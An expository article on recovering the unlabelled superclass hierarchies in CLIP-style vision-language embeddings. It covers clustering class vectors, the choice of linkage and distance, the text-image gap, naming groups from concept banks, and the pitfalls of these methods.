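# Finding the superclasses that a multimodal neural network uses without having been given them as labels

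## What it means for a network to use a superclass it was never given

A superclass is a class that contains smaller classes, as *animal* contains *cat* and *dog*. Image classifiers are neural networks that label each picture with a name from a list written by a person, and the list usually includes only the smaller classes. Studies of trained networks nevertheless find larger groups among the classes, with cat near dog and car near truck, even though neither *animal* nor *vehicle* is on the list. There are now several methods for recovering these groups and for testing whether they affect the network's answers.

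Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, give an example with four classes: frog, cat, dog and horse. A network might group them by biology, separating the three mammals from the amphibian. It might also group them by the usual background of the photographs, since cats and dogs both often appear indoors. Keser and colleagues call the grouping by background a Clever Hans effect, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really following its questioner's body language. Both groupings can support correct labels on ordinary photographs, so two networks that group the classes differently can get the same score on a test set of typical pictures. The difference shows only on unusual pictures. A horse in a living room would probably mislead a network that relies on the background but not one that relies on anatomy. If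 only a dog's tail is visible behind a sofa, the network that relies on the background might do better.

### Superclasses and ontologies

A class P is a superclass of a class C if everything that is a C is also a P. If C(v) stands for "v is a C", the definition reads:

P is a superclass of C if and only if, for all v, C(v) ⇒ P(v).

Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, keep this definition and call the relation "IsParentOf". The definition allows no exceptions. Mammal is a superclass of cat because every cat is a mammal, but "indoor thing" is not, because some cats live in barns. Grouping by background therefore yields a property that most members share, which is not strictly a superclass. Keser and colleagues deliberately relax this rule when naming a group. They accept any feature the members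 share, whether indoor or mammal, because a narrower rule could hide the grouping the network actually formed.

An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of thing in a domain, the relations between them, and assumptions that constrain both, such as that every cat is a mammal. WordNet, a lexical database of English, is the ontology that appears most often in this field. Its nouns form a hierarchy in which birds come under vertebrates and vertebrates under organisms. ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures, takes its categories from those nouns. The 1,000 ImageNet classes on which researchers usually train and test classifiers are all leaves of the hierarchy, with no classes below them (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017, *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*).

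### How CLIP compares pictures with words

Most work on extracting superclasses from vision-language models, networks that handle images and text together, concerns CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced it at OpenAI. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space of that many dimensions. Images and texts share the same space, so the arrow for a photograph can lie near the arrow for a phrase.

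The measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value.

CLIP learns its embeddings by contrastive training on 400 million captioned images. Each step uses a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs, which allows about a billion combinations of one image with one caption. Training raises the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the false ones. It penalises errors both in finding the caption for an image and in finding the image for a caption.

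A network trained in this way can classify pictures without further training on the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder embeds the phrases. The network assigns a picture x with embedding F(x) to the class c whose text embedding e(c) has the highest cosine similarity to F(x). Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way without using any of its 1.28 million training pictures. Because each class is represented only by an embedded phrase, a researcher can look up *animal* in the same space as *cat*.

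### What "absent from the labels" means

A classifier trained on flat labels is clearly never given a superclass such as "animal". Each training picture carries one class from a fixed list, and nothing in the labels indicates that a spaniel is closer to a terrier than to a toaster. Alsallakh and colleagues examined publicly available ImageNet classifiers and found that in more than 98% of their mistakes, the true and predicted classes were either both natural objects, such as plants and animals, or both artifacts, such as vehicles and devices. The classifiers did not use WordNet's hierarchy in training, so the pattern must have come from the pictures and the flat labels.

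CLIP is a less clear case. Radford and colleagues collected its training pairs by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, plus any WordNet entries still missing. The training data therefore very probably included many captions with the word "animal", but it did not include a table that assigns cat and dog to that word and car and truck to another.

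Captions can partly make up for the missing table. One photograph of a labrador may carry the caption "labrador", another "dog" and a third "animal". Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, analysed contrastive training on such captions mathematically and showed that it pulls the text embedding of "dog" towards the average of the image embeddings of all the breeds. Their model is simplified in that only the text embeddings change, but it explains how a hierarchy could arise in the text encoder without anyone writing it down. For CLIP, then, "never given" means that nobody specified the superclass of the classes at hand, although the network may have seen the superclass's name in captions.

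Sometimes the user supplies the superclass. Radford and colleagues found that adding "a type of pet" to the phrase for each class worked well on a set of cat and dog breeds, where "boxer" alone could just as easily refer to an athlete. A result obtained with such phrases is not evidence that the network formed the group on its own.

In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to separate two possible sources of superclass knowledge, picture labels and text. They froze an image encoder trained without text and a language model trained only on text, then trained just the part connecting them on questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?" The pictures covered 1,216 subclasses under 53 superclasses. In the strictest version, no training question mentioned a superclass, yet the combined system still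 recognised superclasses in new pictures at a rate above chance. The information that a koala is an animal could only have come from the language model.

In these experiments, the network could learn a superclass missing from the image labels through text, but only if the pictures in that superclass looked alike. When the researchers shuffled the pictures at random, so that "parrot" might go with bandages, performance on the superclasses fell to chance. It held up when they swapped pictures only within a category, giving "cardinal" the pictures of eagles.

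### Readable, matching, relied upon

Saying that a network "uses" the superclass animal can mean three things, each of which can be wrong in a different way: an observer can read the superclass from the embeddings, the superclass matches the pattern of the outputs, or the outputs depend on the superclass.

A superclass is readable if its subclasses lie close enough together in the embedding space for an outside method, typically one that merges the nearest classes step by step, to find the group. The claim that it is readable fails if an arbitrary regrouping of the same classes fits the embeddings equally well. Nguyen and colleagues made this comparison on ImageNet pictures arranged by WordNet. For each larger class, they counted the unrelated classes that were at least as similar to it as its least similar member, ignoring outliers. The share of these unrelated classes averaged 2.95% in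 the image embeddings of a trained CLIP model, against 32.93% after they shuffled the hierarchy, so WordNet's grouping is clearly readable in those embeddings.

An observer can also read the hierarchy, though less cleanly, when nothing has been learned. An image encoder with random weights gave 27.88%, against 56.80% for the shuffled hierarchy, and raw pixels gave 26.51%, against 50.95%. This is because pictures of related things resemble one another to some degree. A group that an observer can read from the embeddings may therefore reflect the photographs more than anything the network has learned, and its presence is not evidence that the network's answers depend on it.

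If the superclass animal matches the network's outputs, the network mistakes cats for dogs more often than for trucks. One can test this from the outputs alone. *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* (Kang and Lin, 2021) derives a class hierarchy from the confusion matrix, the table that records how often a classifier mistakes each class for each other class. Frequent confusion between classes inside and outside the superclass would count against a match, as would a tree that gave different answers from the network when used as a classifier. Schwalbe and colleagues compared the accuracy of such trees with that of direct zero-shot classification and found the two close for 10 classes but far apart for 1,000, so a tree built directly from the embeddings can be a poor guide to the outputs.

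Even a good match doesn't show what caused it. Cats and dogs both have fur and four legs, and both are often seen in living rooms. A network that detected only these features, and had no representation of animals in general, would still confuse cats with dogs and only rarely with trucks.

Reliance is the hardest of the three to establish, as zero-shot classification illustrates. CLIP chooses between frog, cat, dog and horse by computing four similarities, one for each name, and none of them involves "mammal". In an extracted tree, researchers represent the mammals by a point p, which they compute afterwards by averaging the embeddings of the subclasses. We can then write the embeddings of cat and dog each as p plus a remainder. When we compare cat with dog, p cancels out, and when we compare cat with frog, it remains, as if the network were using p as a superclass. But we can rewrite the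 embeddings of any set of classes this way, even cat and truck, so the rewriting does not show that the network relies on a superclass.

Evidence that a network relies on a superclass has to come from an intervention, in which a researcher predicts the effect of a change to the internal representation and then makes that change. Suppose the researcher removes whatever distinguishes mammals from amphibians in the embedding of a cat picture. The result counts against the claim of reliance if the network still chooses between cat and frog as firmly as before, or if the change disturbs its choice between cat and dog as much as its choice between cat and frog.

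A cruder test is to change the picture, and several groups have done this with backgrounds. The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of their photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP classified 88.3% of the waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 kinds of setting. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 percentage points on average, with almost no loss for some classes and more than 50 points for others. The editing itself may have caused some of that loss.

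Other results suggest that backgrounds matter less on everyday pictures. Agarwal and colleagues traced only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on the original ImageNet images to the background, compared with 46.6% to confusions between classes that look alike. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) re-examined CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds. The gap in accuracy between the two sets remained after the backgrounds were removed, so something else in the pictures must account for part of it. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to misleading visual correlations than linear classifiers were.

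The concern raised by the frog and horse examples is therefore real for some classes but slight for others. These experiments show that a network's answer can depend on the background, but they did not test for superclasses missing from the labels. A network can be sensitive to grass or water without grouping its classes by them.

### Why people want to know

One reason to look for a network's superclasses is to catch groupings by irrelevant features before the system goes into use. Keser and colleagues expect vision-language models to be prone to such groupings, because things photographed in similar places also appear in similar captions. Schwalbe and colleagues mention a network that groups man and woman mainly by hair instead of under *person*. Measuring accuracy on familiar pictures would not reveal such a grouping, but a reader can often spot it in a small tree.

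The other reason is to check a perception system against existing written domain knowledge. Keser and colleagues give the example of an object that fits none of the known subclasses. The system should handle it differently if it is a *static object* than if it is an *animal*, and an ontology can state that distinction in advance. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore measure the extracted tree's plausibility, which is how closely it agrees with a human taxonomy, and its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the network's own behaviour. An implausible tree points to a fault in the network only if the tree is faithful, since otherwise the fault may lie in the extraction.

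The evidence needed depends on the purpose. If a grouping by background can be read from the network, that is enough reason to collect test pictures with unusual backgrounds, which takes little effort. An engineer who wants to certify that a system uses the right features to tell animals from static objects needs evidence that the system relies on those features.

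## Grouping the given subclasses into a tree

Keser and colleagues start with a list of subclasses that the user chooses. They represent each subclass by one vector and merge the vectors, closest first, until a single group remains. The merges form a tree with the subclasses as its leaves. Each inner node is a group of subclasses and so a candidate superclass. It has no name until a researcher finds one in a list of words. Schwalbe and colleagues keep this procedure but change several of its settings.

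### One vector for each subclass

The simplest way to get a vector for each subclass is to embed the phrase that zero-shot classification already uses, such as "a photo of a cat". This requires no pictures. CLIP learned from captions, and people rarely caption a photograph with a single noun, so "a photo of a cat" resembles the training data more than "cat" does. Keser and colleagues obtained more accurate trees with the longer phrase, and the improvement was largest for the weakest of their three CLIP models.

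A short phrase can still be ambiguous. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and if its vector lies near the wrong sense, the clustering will put the class in the wrong half of the tree. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore took their wording from WordNet, which gives synonyms and a definition for each sense of a word. For each class, they wrote one phrase per synonym, one naming all the synonyms, and one combining "a photo of a" with the definition. They then averaged the embeddings of these phrases to get the vector for the class.

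Schwalbe and colleagues also had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, list the visible features of each class. Its list for "kitty" included whiskers, pointed ears and retractable claws, but also a comment that cats like napping. Vectors made only from these lists distinguished the classes worst, perhaps because many different animals have pointed ears. Adding the lists to the WordNet phrases did not improve results on general-purpose image datasets, so they used the lists only for a dataset of 200 bird species.

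Including WordNet definitions in the phrases makes it harder to tell whether the network formed a superclass on its own. WordNet defines a cat as a feline mammal and a truck as an automotive vehicle, so a phrase that includes the definition names a superclass, as "a type of pet" does and "a photo of a cat" does not. Some of the grouping in the finished tree may therefore come from WordNet rather than from the network.

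The researcher can also use pictures of each subclass, embedding them with the image encoder and averaging the results. Keser and colleagues tried one, five and ten pictures per class. They kept the number small because the running time of standard clustering grows with the cube of the number of vectors, but their trees seemed to improve as they added pictures. Schwalbe and colleagues averaged over the training pictures of each class before clustering, which leaves one vector per class however many pictures there are. Averages over many pictures are also stable. The largest change they saw was a class swapping its nearest neighbour in the tree for its second-nearest. They also tried representing each class by the mean of its text vector and its image vector.

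When CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases, it uses the text vectors but not the average of each class's pictures. A tree of text vectors therefore groups vectors that the classifier uses. A tree of image averages shows where the pictures lie in the embedding space, but not how the phrases divide that space.

### The gap between text and images

CLIP embeds texts and pictures in one space, but they occupy separate regions of it. Keser and colleagues found this in every CLIP model they examined when they plotted the embedded test pictures of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, together with the embedded class phrases. The two were separate even though training had pulled each caption towards its own picture.

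The usual explanation is that the two encoders start from unrelated random weights, so their outputs are already apart before training, and contrastive training does little to bring them together. This training compares matching pairs with mismatched ones, so the absolute distance within a matching pair hardly matters.

A small calculation shows how a gap can survive. Let the unit vector u stand for the content of a picture and the unit vector v for the content of a caption. Now give every picture an extra coordinate of −½ and every caption an extra coordinate of +½, and shrink the rest so that the vectors still have length 1:

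picture = (√¾ u, −½), caption = (√¾ v, +½).

The cosine similarity of a picture and a caption is now ¾(u · v) − ¼. This increases with u · v, so the gap doesn't change which caption best matches a picture. But a picture and a caption with identical content have a similarity of only 0.5, while two pictures have a similarity of ¾(u · u′) + ¼, which is about 0.82 if their contents are 40° apart. So a photograph of a cat can be closer to a photograph of a horse than to the phrase "a photo of a cat".

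This kind of gap doesn't affect the clustering if all the subclass vectors come from the same source. The cosine distance between two pictures becomes ¾(1 − u · u′), so all the distances shrink by the same factor and the tree stays the same. Mixing sources would be a mistake, because the top of the tree might simply separate the subclasses represented by phrases from those represented by pictures. The gap also matters when a researcher names a group of pictures by finding the word closest to it.

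A network's text tree and image tree differ greatly in practice, although a constant offset alone would leave them identical. For each of 13 vision-language models, Schwalbe and colleagues counted the insertions, deletions and renamings needed to turn one tree into the other. They divided this count by the number of edits needed to delete the whole tree and build the other from nothing. The models' averages ranged from 0.56 to 0.65, whereas two random binary trees with 100 or more leaves score about 0.5. By this measure, the text tree and the image tree of the same model are no more alike than random trees.

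The measure is severe, since most nodes of a binary tree lie near the leaves. Two trees could both separate animals from vehicles at the top and still score badly because they disagree lower down. Even so, it would be misleading to speak of *the* hierarchy of a vision-language model without saying which encoder it came from. One image tree, from Google's SigLIP, paired bird with deer. Shared outdoor scenery might explain that pairing, but Schwalbe and colleagues did not test this.

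### Merging the closest groups

Agglomerative hierarchical clustering, the standard technique in this work, starts with every vector in a group of its own. It merges the two closest groups, measures the distances again and repeats, so that k subclasses always produce k − 1 merges. The tree depends on the distance d between two vectors and on the linkage, which is the rule for the distance between two groups A and B. There are four common linkages:

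- Single linkage takes the smallest distance between a member of A and a member of B.
- Complete linkage takes the largest such distance.
- Average linkage takes the mean over all pairs, D(A, B) = (1 / |A||B|) Σ d(a, b), where a runs over A and b over B.
- Ward linkage takes the amount by which a merge would increase the total squared Euclidean distance of the vectors from the mean of their group.

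Schwalbe and colleagues then compute a vector for each new parent P from its two children, C₁ and C₂:

e(P) = (e(C₁) + e(C₂)) / ‖e(C₁) + e(C₂)‖.

Each parent's vector is the normalised mean of its children's vectors, which is their average rescaled to length 1. It lies halfway between the children in angle. The parent vectors do not affect the merging, because average linkage depends only on the distances between leaves. A researcher uses them to name the groups or to sort new pictures with the tree.

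### An example with five classes

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but unit vectors in a plane are enough to show the procedure. Suppose the vectors for five subclasses point in these directions: cat 10°, dog 20°, horse 50°, car 90° and truck 105°. The table gives the cosine distance for each pair.

| | dog | horse | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.015 | 0.234 | 0.826 | 1.087 |
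| dog | | 0.134 | 0.658 | 0.913 |
| horse | | | 0.234 | 0.426 |
| car | | | | 0.034 |

Cat and dog are the closest pair and merge at a distance of 0.015. Car and truck merge next, at 0.034. Under average linkage, horse's distance from the cat-dog group is the mean of 0.234 and 0.134, which is 0.184, and its distance from the car-truck group is the mean of 0.234 and 0.426, which is 0.330. Horse therefore merges with cat and dog. The last merge, at 0.691, joins the three animals with the two vehicles.

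The parent of cat and dog points to 15°, and the parent of car and truck points to 97.5°. The parent of all three animals points to 32.5°, halfway between 15° and horse at 50°. The root points to 65°, halfway between the animals' parent at 32.5° and the vehicles' parent at 97.5°.

If horse moves from 50° to 60° and everything else stays in place, its average distance from cat and dog rises to 0.296 and its average distance from car and truck falls to 0.213, so horse joins the vehicles. A network might place horse there if the captions for horse images often mentioned riding or carriages. The new tree looks as definite as the old one, even though a 10° shift in one vector changed the superclass. Anyone who publishes such a tree should therefore also publish the merge distances and the distance to the second-closest group.

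### Choosing the distance and the linkage

All four linkages produce the same tree when horse is at 50°. They produce different trees when a class lies near the boundary, as horse does at 57°.

| Linkage | Horse to cat-dog | Horse to car-truck | Horse joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.201 | 0.161 | vehicles |
| Average | 0.260 | 0.246 | vehicles |
| Complete | 0.318 | 0.331 | animals |
| Ward | 0.341 | 0.317 | vehicles |

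Single linkage compares only the nearest member of each group, so horse joins the group with car, which is nearer than dog. Complete linkage compares only the farthest member, so horse joins the group with cat, because truck is slightly farther away. Neither grouping is the true one, because the vectors do not determine a single superclass for horse.

Keser and colleagues chose by experiment, trying the four linkages with three distances: cosine, Euclidean (the straight-line distance) and Manhattan (the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate). They scored each tree by how accurately it sorted CIFAR-10 pictures into the ten classes and by how little accuracy it lost compared with direct zero-shot classification. Manhattan distance with complete linkage worked best for building the tree, and cosine similarity worked best for sorting pictures with it. They did not cross-validate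 the choice by checking it on data that had played no part in making it, and they presented the result only as a guide for further work.

Schwalbe and colleagues argued from the way CLIP works. Training and zero-shot classification both use cosine similarity, so they used it for the clustering as well and combined it with average linkage, a standard setting. For vectors of length 1, the difference between cosine and Euclidean distance is small, since

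‖a − b‖² = 2(1 − cos(a, b)).

The two distances put all pairs in the same order and so lead to the same tree under single or complete linkage.

Manhattan distance behaves differently because it depends on the direction of the coordinate axes. With horse at 57° and complete linkage, horse is 1.105 from cat-dog and 0.931 from car-truck in Manhattan distance, so it joins the vehicles. Rotating all five vectors by 45° changes these distances to 0.940 and 1.136, so horse joins the animals, even though the angles between the classes stay the same. Applying the same rotation to the outputs of both encoders doesn't change the value of CLIP's training objective.

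This is a good reason to prefer cosine distance in principle, but it does not explain why Manhattan distance did better in the experiment. The individual coordinates of a trained network may contain some useful information, or the result may be due to chance, since the experiment used only ten classes and one set of pictures. A sensible precaution is to build the tree with several settings and rely only on the groups that appear in all of them.

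### The same idea in ordinary classifiers

Clustering class vectors predates its use on CLIP. In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) applied it to ordinary image classifiers and called the result a neural-backed decision tree. The last layer of such a classifier has a row of weights wₖ for each class k. The earlier layers turn a picture into a vector x, and the score of class k is wₖ · x plus a constant. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so each row of weights serves the same function as an embedded phrase in zero-shot classification.

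Wan and colleagues scaled each row to length 1 and clustered the rows. They represented an inner node by the average of all the leaves below it, whereas Schwalbe and colleagues averaged the node's two children. In the five-class example, the average of cat, dog and horse points to 26.5°, while the midpoint between horse and the cat-dog parent is at 32.5°, because horse counts for a third of the superclass in the first calculation and half in the second. In a lopsided tree, a single class that joins late can therefore move the parent far towards itself under Schwalbe and colleagues' rule.

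Averaging has a simple consequence for the scores:

x · (w₁ + … + wₙ)/n = (x · w₁ + … + x · wₙ)/n.

A superclass's score is the mean of its subclasses' scores. Wan and colleagues used this identity to save computation by running the tree on the network's ordinary outputs. It also means that the inner nodes contain no information beyond the class vectors. The same is true of the parents in a CLIP tree, except that they are rescaled to length 1.

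Wan and colleagues preferred to build the tree from the network's weights rather than from WordNet because things related in meaning do not always look alike. In WordNet, a bird is closer to a cat than to a plane, but in photographs a bird in the sky often looks more like a plane. After the network was trained further to fit the tree, the tree from the weights reached 77.09% accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, compared with 74.08% for WordNet's tree.

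The quality of the network affects the tree. A large network with 97.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 yielded a tree that separated all the animals from all the vehicles. The tree from a smaller network with 93.64% accuracy grouped frog, cat and airplane together. Wan and colleagues concluded that a weak network's tree is little help in understanding a strong network's decisions, though two networks are weak evidence for a general rule.

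Using a classifier's last layer limits the method to the classes the classifier was trained on. Vision-language models remove this limit because they can turn a phrase describing any class into a vector. They can also produce vectors for the names of possible superclasses, which have no row in an ordinary classifier's last layer.

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, compared the two kinds of class vector. They built one tree from averaged CLIP image embeddings and another from the weights of a linear classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings, then trained a new classifier on each tree. The classifier that used the image-average tree did better on four of five image datasets, by 3.16 percentage points on human actions and by less on the other three. The one that used the weight-based tree did slightly better on bird species.

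### Where the assumptions fail

The procedure assumes that one point can represent a class, but the pictures of a class form a cloud, which may be wide, narrow or split into several parts. Suppose that half of all horse pictures lie at 20° and the other half at 80°. Their average points to 50°, where there are no horse pictures, and the clustering treats this class exactly like one whose pictures all lie at 50°. The average has length 0.87 for the split class and 1 for the compact one, but cosine distance ignores length.

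Schwalbe and colleagues (2026) defend using a single point for each class by citing Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2025), who studied classes as distributions and found that one vector is usually a good approximation. Two of those three researchers also worked on the 2026 paper. Schwalbe and colleagues give scattered, overlapping or unequally wide classes as possible reasons why their trees differ from the network's answers, and they recommend using distributions in future work. A simple check is to build the tree from several random subsets of the pictures and see whether it changes. This would reveal an unstable average, but not a class that consistently falls into two parts.

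A parent also need not lie midway between its children. Keser and colleagues assume that subclasses are spread evenly around their superclass, but admit that this is generally untrue. Among all vectors of length 1, the normalised mean has the smallest total cosine distance from the vectors that went into it. That makes it the best summary of the listed subclasses by this measure, but those subclasses may not represent the whole superclass well. The average of cat, dog and horse represents large furry mammals better than it represents animals, a class that also includes jellyfish. If the user adds ten more breeds of dog, the parent may move towards dogs, although the meaning of "animal" has not changed.

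Merging two groups at a time also forces every split to be binary. If cat, dog and horse were equally far from one another, the algorithm would still pair two of them first, and a reader could mistake the pair for a superclass. The trees also become very deep. A balanced binary tree for 1,000 classes has about 10 levels, whereas those of Schwalbe and colleagues had an average maximum depth of 51. This depth means many merges add only one class or a small group to a large one. Few of the resulting groups are likely to have a name.

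Wang and Paschke deal with this by pruning every inner node whose merge distance falls below a threshold and attaching its children to the node above. In the five-class example, a threshold of 0.02 removes only the cat-dog node and leaves a three-way split between cat, dog and horse. A threshold of 0.05 also removes the car-truck node, so car and truck attach directly to the root and the vehicle superclass disappears. The superclasses therefore depend on the threshold, which Wang and Paschke adjusted separately for each picture set in their main comparisons until exactly four inner nodes remained.

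Pruning does not help with classes that belong to several superclasses. A horse is an animal and a means of transport, and a cat is a mammal and a pet. Each class in a tree has only one parent, so the clustering puts it under one or the other. When horse moves from 50° to 60° in the example, it still resembles the animals, but the tree no longer shows this. Wang and Paschke call the fixed tree a strong assumption that may fail where categories overlap. A superclass's absence from the tree is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it, because a competing grouping may have displaced it.

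Finally, the procedure assumes that vectors are close because the classes are related in meaning. Keser and colleagues also assume that any point between two class vectors corresponds to some concept, which they call a very strong assumption. Vectors can be close for other reasons, most obviously because the photographs have similar backgrounds. If a class vector is an average of whole-picture embeddings, the vector for "cat" also reflects the sofas in the pictures. Averaging over more pictures removes backgrounds that vary between pictures, but not those typical of the class.

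*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025), by several of the same researchers, examines a related problem in Net2Vec, a technique that learns a vector for a concept from example pictures and uses it to mark where the concept appears in an image. The researchers replaced the backgrounds in three ways and tested more than 50 concepts in seven network designs. The vectors often captured the background as well as the concept. Some performed worse on road scenes, which matters for a system that has to recognise an animal on a road. Even versions of the replacement that needed few resources made the vectors more robust.

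These results do not apply directly to the trees, because Net2Vec learns to distinguish the concept's region of the picture from the rest. A plain average over whole pictures does not, so the background probably affects it more. The same remedy should still work. If a researcher pastes the objects of every class onto the same random collection of backgrounds, the backgrounds contribute roughly the same amount to each average and no longer make particular classes more similar. If cat and dog were still close, it would be for some other reason. Schwalbe and colleagues list removing background bias as future work, so their published image trees may still contain it. Text vectors do not depend on the photographs, but they are still affected by captions that mention sofas along with cats.

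### A tree for any input

Hierarchical clustering returns a tree even when the data has no groups. In 512 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that typically differs from 0 by about 0.04. A thousand such vectors have no meaningful structure, but the algorithm will still perform 999 merges and connect them all. A reader could detect this from the merge distances, nearly all of which would be close to 1, but the usual drawing of a tree with named nodes omits them.

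A classifier built on the tree can perform well even if the tree's groups are meaningless. As a control, Wang and Paschke also built trees by clustering random vectors, then trained the weights at each node as usual. On CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 90.82% accuracy with the random tree and 92.26% with the tree from CLIP's image embeddings, so training almost entirely made up for the meaningless groups. The difference was larger with 200 classes of everyday objects, at 60.35% against 71.24%. Keser and colleagues and Schwalbe and colleagues do not train the nodes of their trees, so a bad grouping is more likely to show in their results.

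A particular tree can be evidence if someone predicted its shape beforehand. CIFAR-10 has six animals and four vehicles. If a tree splits at the top into a group of six and a group of four, and the class names are assigned at random, the animals and vehicles will separate in only 1 of 210 cases. The clean split that Wan and colleagues found in their better network is therefore unlikely to be luck. With three animals and two vehicles, as in the example above, the chance is 1 in 10, which is too high for a clean split to be strong evidence. The photographs themselves could still explain the split, since WordNet's groups are partly readable even from raw pixels. Researchers should therefore run the same clustering on an untrained network, and attribute to learning only the groups that are absent there.

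## Naming the groups and testing the names

Clustering gives each group a list of members and a vector, but no name. Researchers can name a group by finding the word whose vector is closest to the group's, since a vision-language model also turns words into vectors, or by finding a term that covers all the members. Both methods produce a word even if the members have nothing in common, so the name is a hypothesis that needs its own test.

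### The nearest word in a concept bank

To find the closest word, a researcher needs a concept bank, a fixed list of words that may serve as names. Keser and colleagues draw theirs from ConceptNet, a public database that links everyday words by relations such as "is a" and "part of". For each subclass in a group, they collect the words that ConceptNet links to it by one of five relations: is a, part of, has a, has property and made of. They pool the words for all the members and embed each one in the same way as the subclasses. The group then takes the word whose vector lies at the smallest straight-line distance from its own vector p:

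name(p) = the word w in the pool with the smallest ‖p − e(w)‖.

The five relations yield far more than superclasses in the strict sense. The candidate names for cat might include *mammal*, *whiskers* and *soft*, and those for car might include *wheel* and *metal*. This wide pool allows a group based on a shared setting to receive a name such as *indoor*, but it also makes the names' meaning less exact. Keser and colleagues left the effect of narrower pools to future work.

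Because the words are pooled, a word qualifies even if ConceptNet links it to only one member. In a group of cat, dog and horse, *saddle* could become the group's name just because it is linked to horse. A stricter rule would keep only words linked to every member, but one missing link in ConceptNet could remove the best name.

The rule also sets no upper limit on distance, so a group is named after the nearest word however far away it is. A sensible safeguard would be to measure how far familiar superclass words usually lie from the average of their subclasses, and to leave a group unnamed if its nearest word is much farther away than that.

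### One name for each group

Nearest-word naming can give several groups the same name. This happens easily in a tree, because a group and the smaller groups inside it often have similar vectors. Schwalbe and colleagues avoid duplicates by naming all the groups at once and using each word at most once. Their concept bank consists of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, and they embed each entry the same way as the subclasses. A word can name a group without having a recorded link to its members.

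To pair the groups with words, they use linear sum assignment, a standard method for matching two lists at the lowest total cost. The cost of giving a word to a group is the cosine distance d between their vectors. If σ(i) is the word for parent pᵢ, the method finds the choice of n different words that minimises

d(p₁, e(σ(1))) + d(p₂, e(σ(2))) + … + d(pₙ, e(σ(n))).

The five-class example shows how this differs from taking the nearest word. The parent of cat and dog pointed to 15°, the parent of all three animals to 32.5°, and the parent of car and truck to 97.5°. Suppose the concept bank contains only *animal* at 25°, *mammal* at 45° and *vehicle* at 95°. The table gives the cost of each pairing.

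| Group | *animal* | *mammal* | *vehicle* |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.015 | 0.134 | 0.826 |
| cat, dog, horse | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.538 |
| car, truck | 0.699 | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The nearest word to both animal groups is *animal*, but the one-to-one rule allows only one of them to have it. Giving *animal* to the larger group leaves *mammal* for the cat-dog group, for a total distance of 0.143. Swapping the names reduces the total to 0.039, so linear sum assignment swaps them, although *animal* is closer to the larger group. The resulting names wrongly make *animal* a subclass of *mammal*.

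Adding *pet* to the bank at 10° corrects both names. The cat-dog group is now named *pet*, with a cost of 0.004, and the group of three is named *animal*. A word missing from the bank can therefore lead to a bad name for a group even when the bank contains a good one for it.

Neither method checks that a parent's name is more general than its child's. One of the example trees that Schwalbe and colleagues extracted from SigLIP has a node named *equine* directly below a node named *canine*. The one-to-one rule also becomes harder to satisfy as the tree grows, because every group needs a different word even if it differs from its neighbour by a single class. If names could repeat, readers could at least see where the bank has no word for the difference between two groups.

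At each node, Schwalbe and colleagues compare the picture with the averaged vectors of the child nodes, not with the vectors of the nodes' names. The names therefore don't affect how the tree sorts pictures, so the tree's accuracy is not evidence that the names are right.

### Names from the list of members

Wan and colleagues worked with ordinary image classifiers, which cannot embed words, so they named each group with the most specific WordNet term that covers all its members. In their example, cat and dog share the terms *mammal* and *living thing*, so the group is named *mammal*. A name found this way is a superclass in the strict sense, but it can be too broad to be useful. The group of frog, cat and airplane in their weaker network's tree would have to be named something like *object*.

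This method also misses any group that WordNet does not treat as a kind of thing. Wan and colleagues give the examples of a pencil and a wire, which are both cylindrical, and a fish and a boat, which are both found in water. Such groups appeared throughout their tree for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The researchers looked at the pictures and gave some of the tree's nodes meanings such as "cylindrical" and "blue background", which the automatic method could not have supplied.

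A language model has a larger vocabulary. Wang and Paschke send a language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the names of the classes below each node and ask it to give each cluster a short name that does not overlap with the others. They work down from the top of the tree, naming the children of one node together. They found that the usual CLIP models gave coherent trees for everyday objects and actions, but advise checking the trees by hand in specialised fields.

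The language model receives only a list of words, without the pictures or the vectors, and returns a phrase that fits the list. Given "cat" and "dog", it may well return "domestic animals" whether the network grouped them by anatomy, by fur or by a shared background such as a sofa. It would probably also return a phrase for a group made at random.

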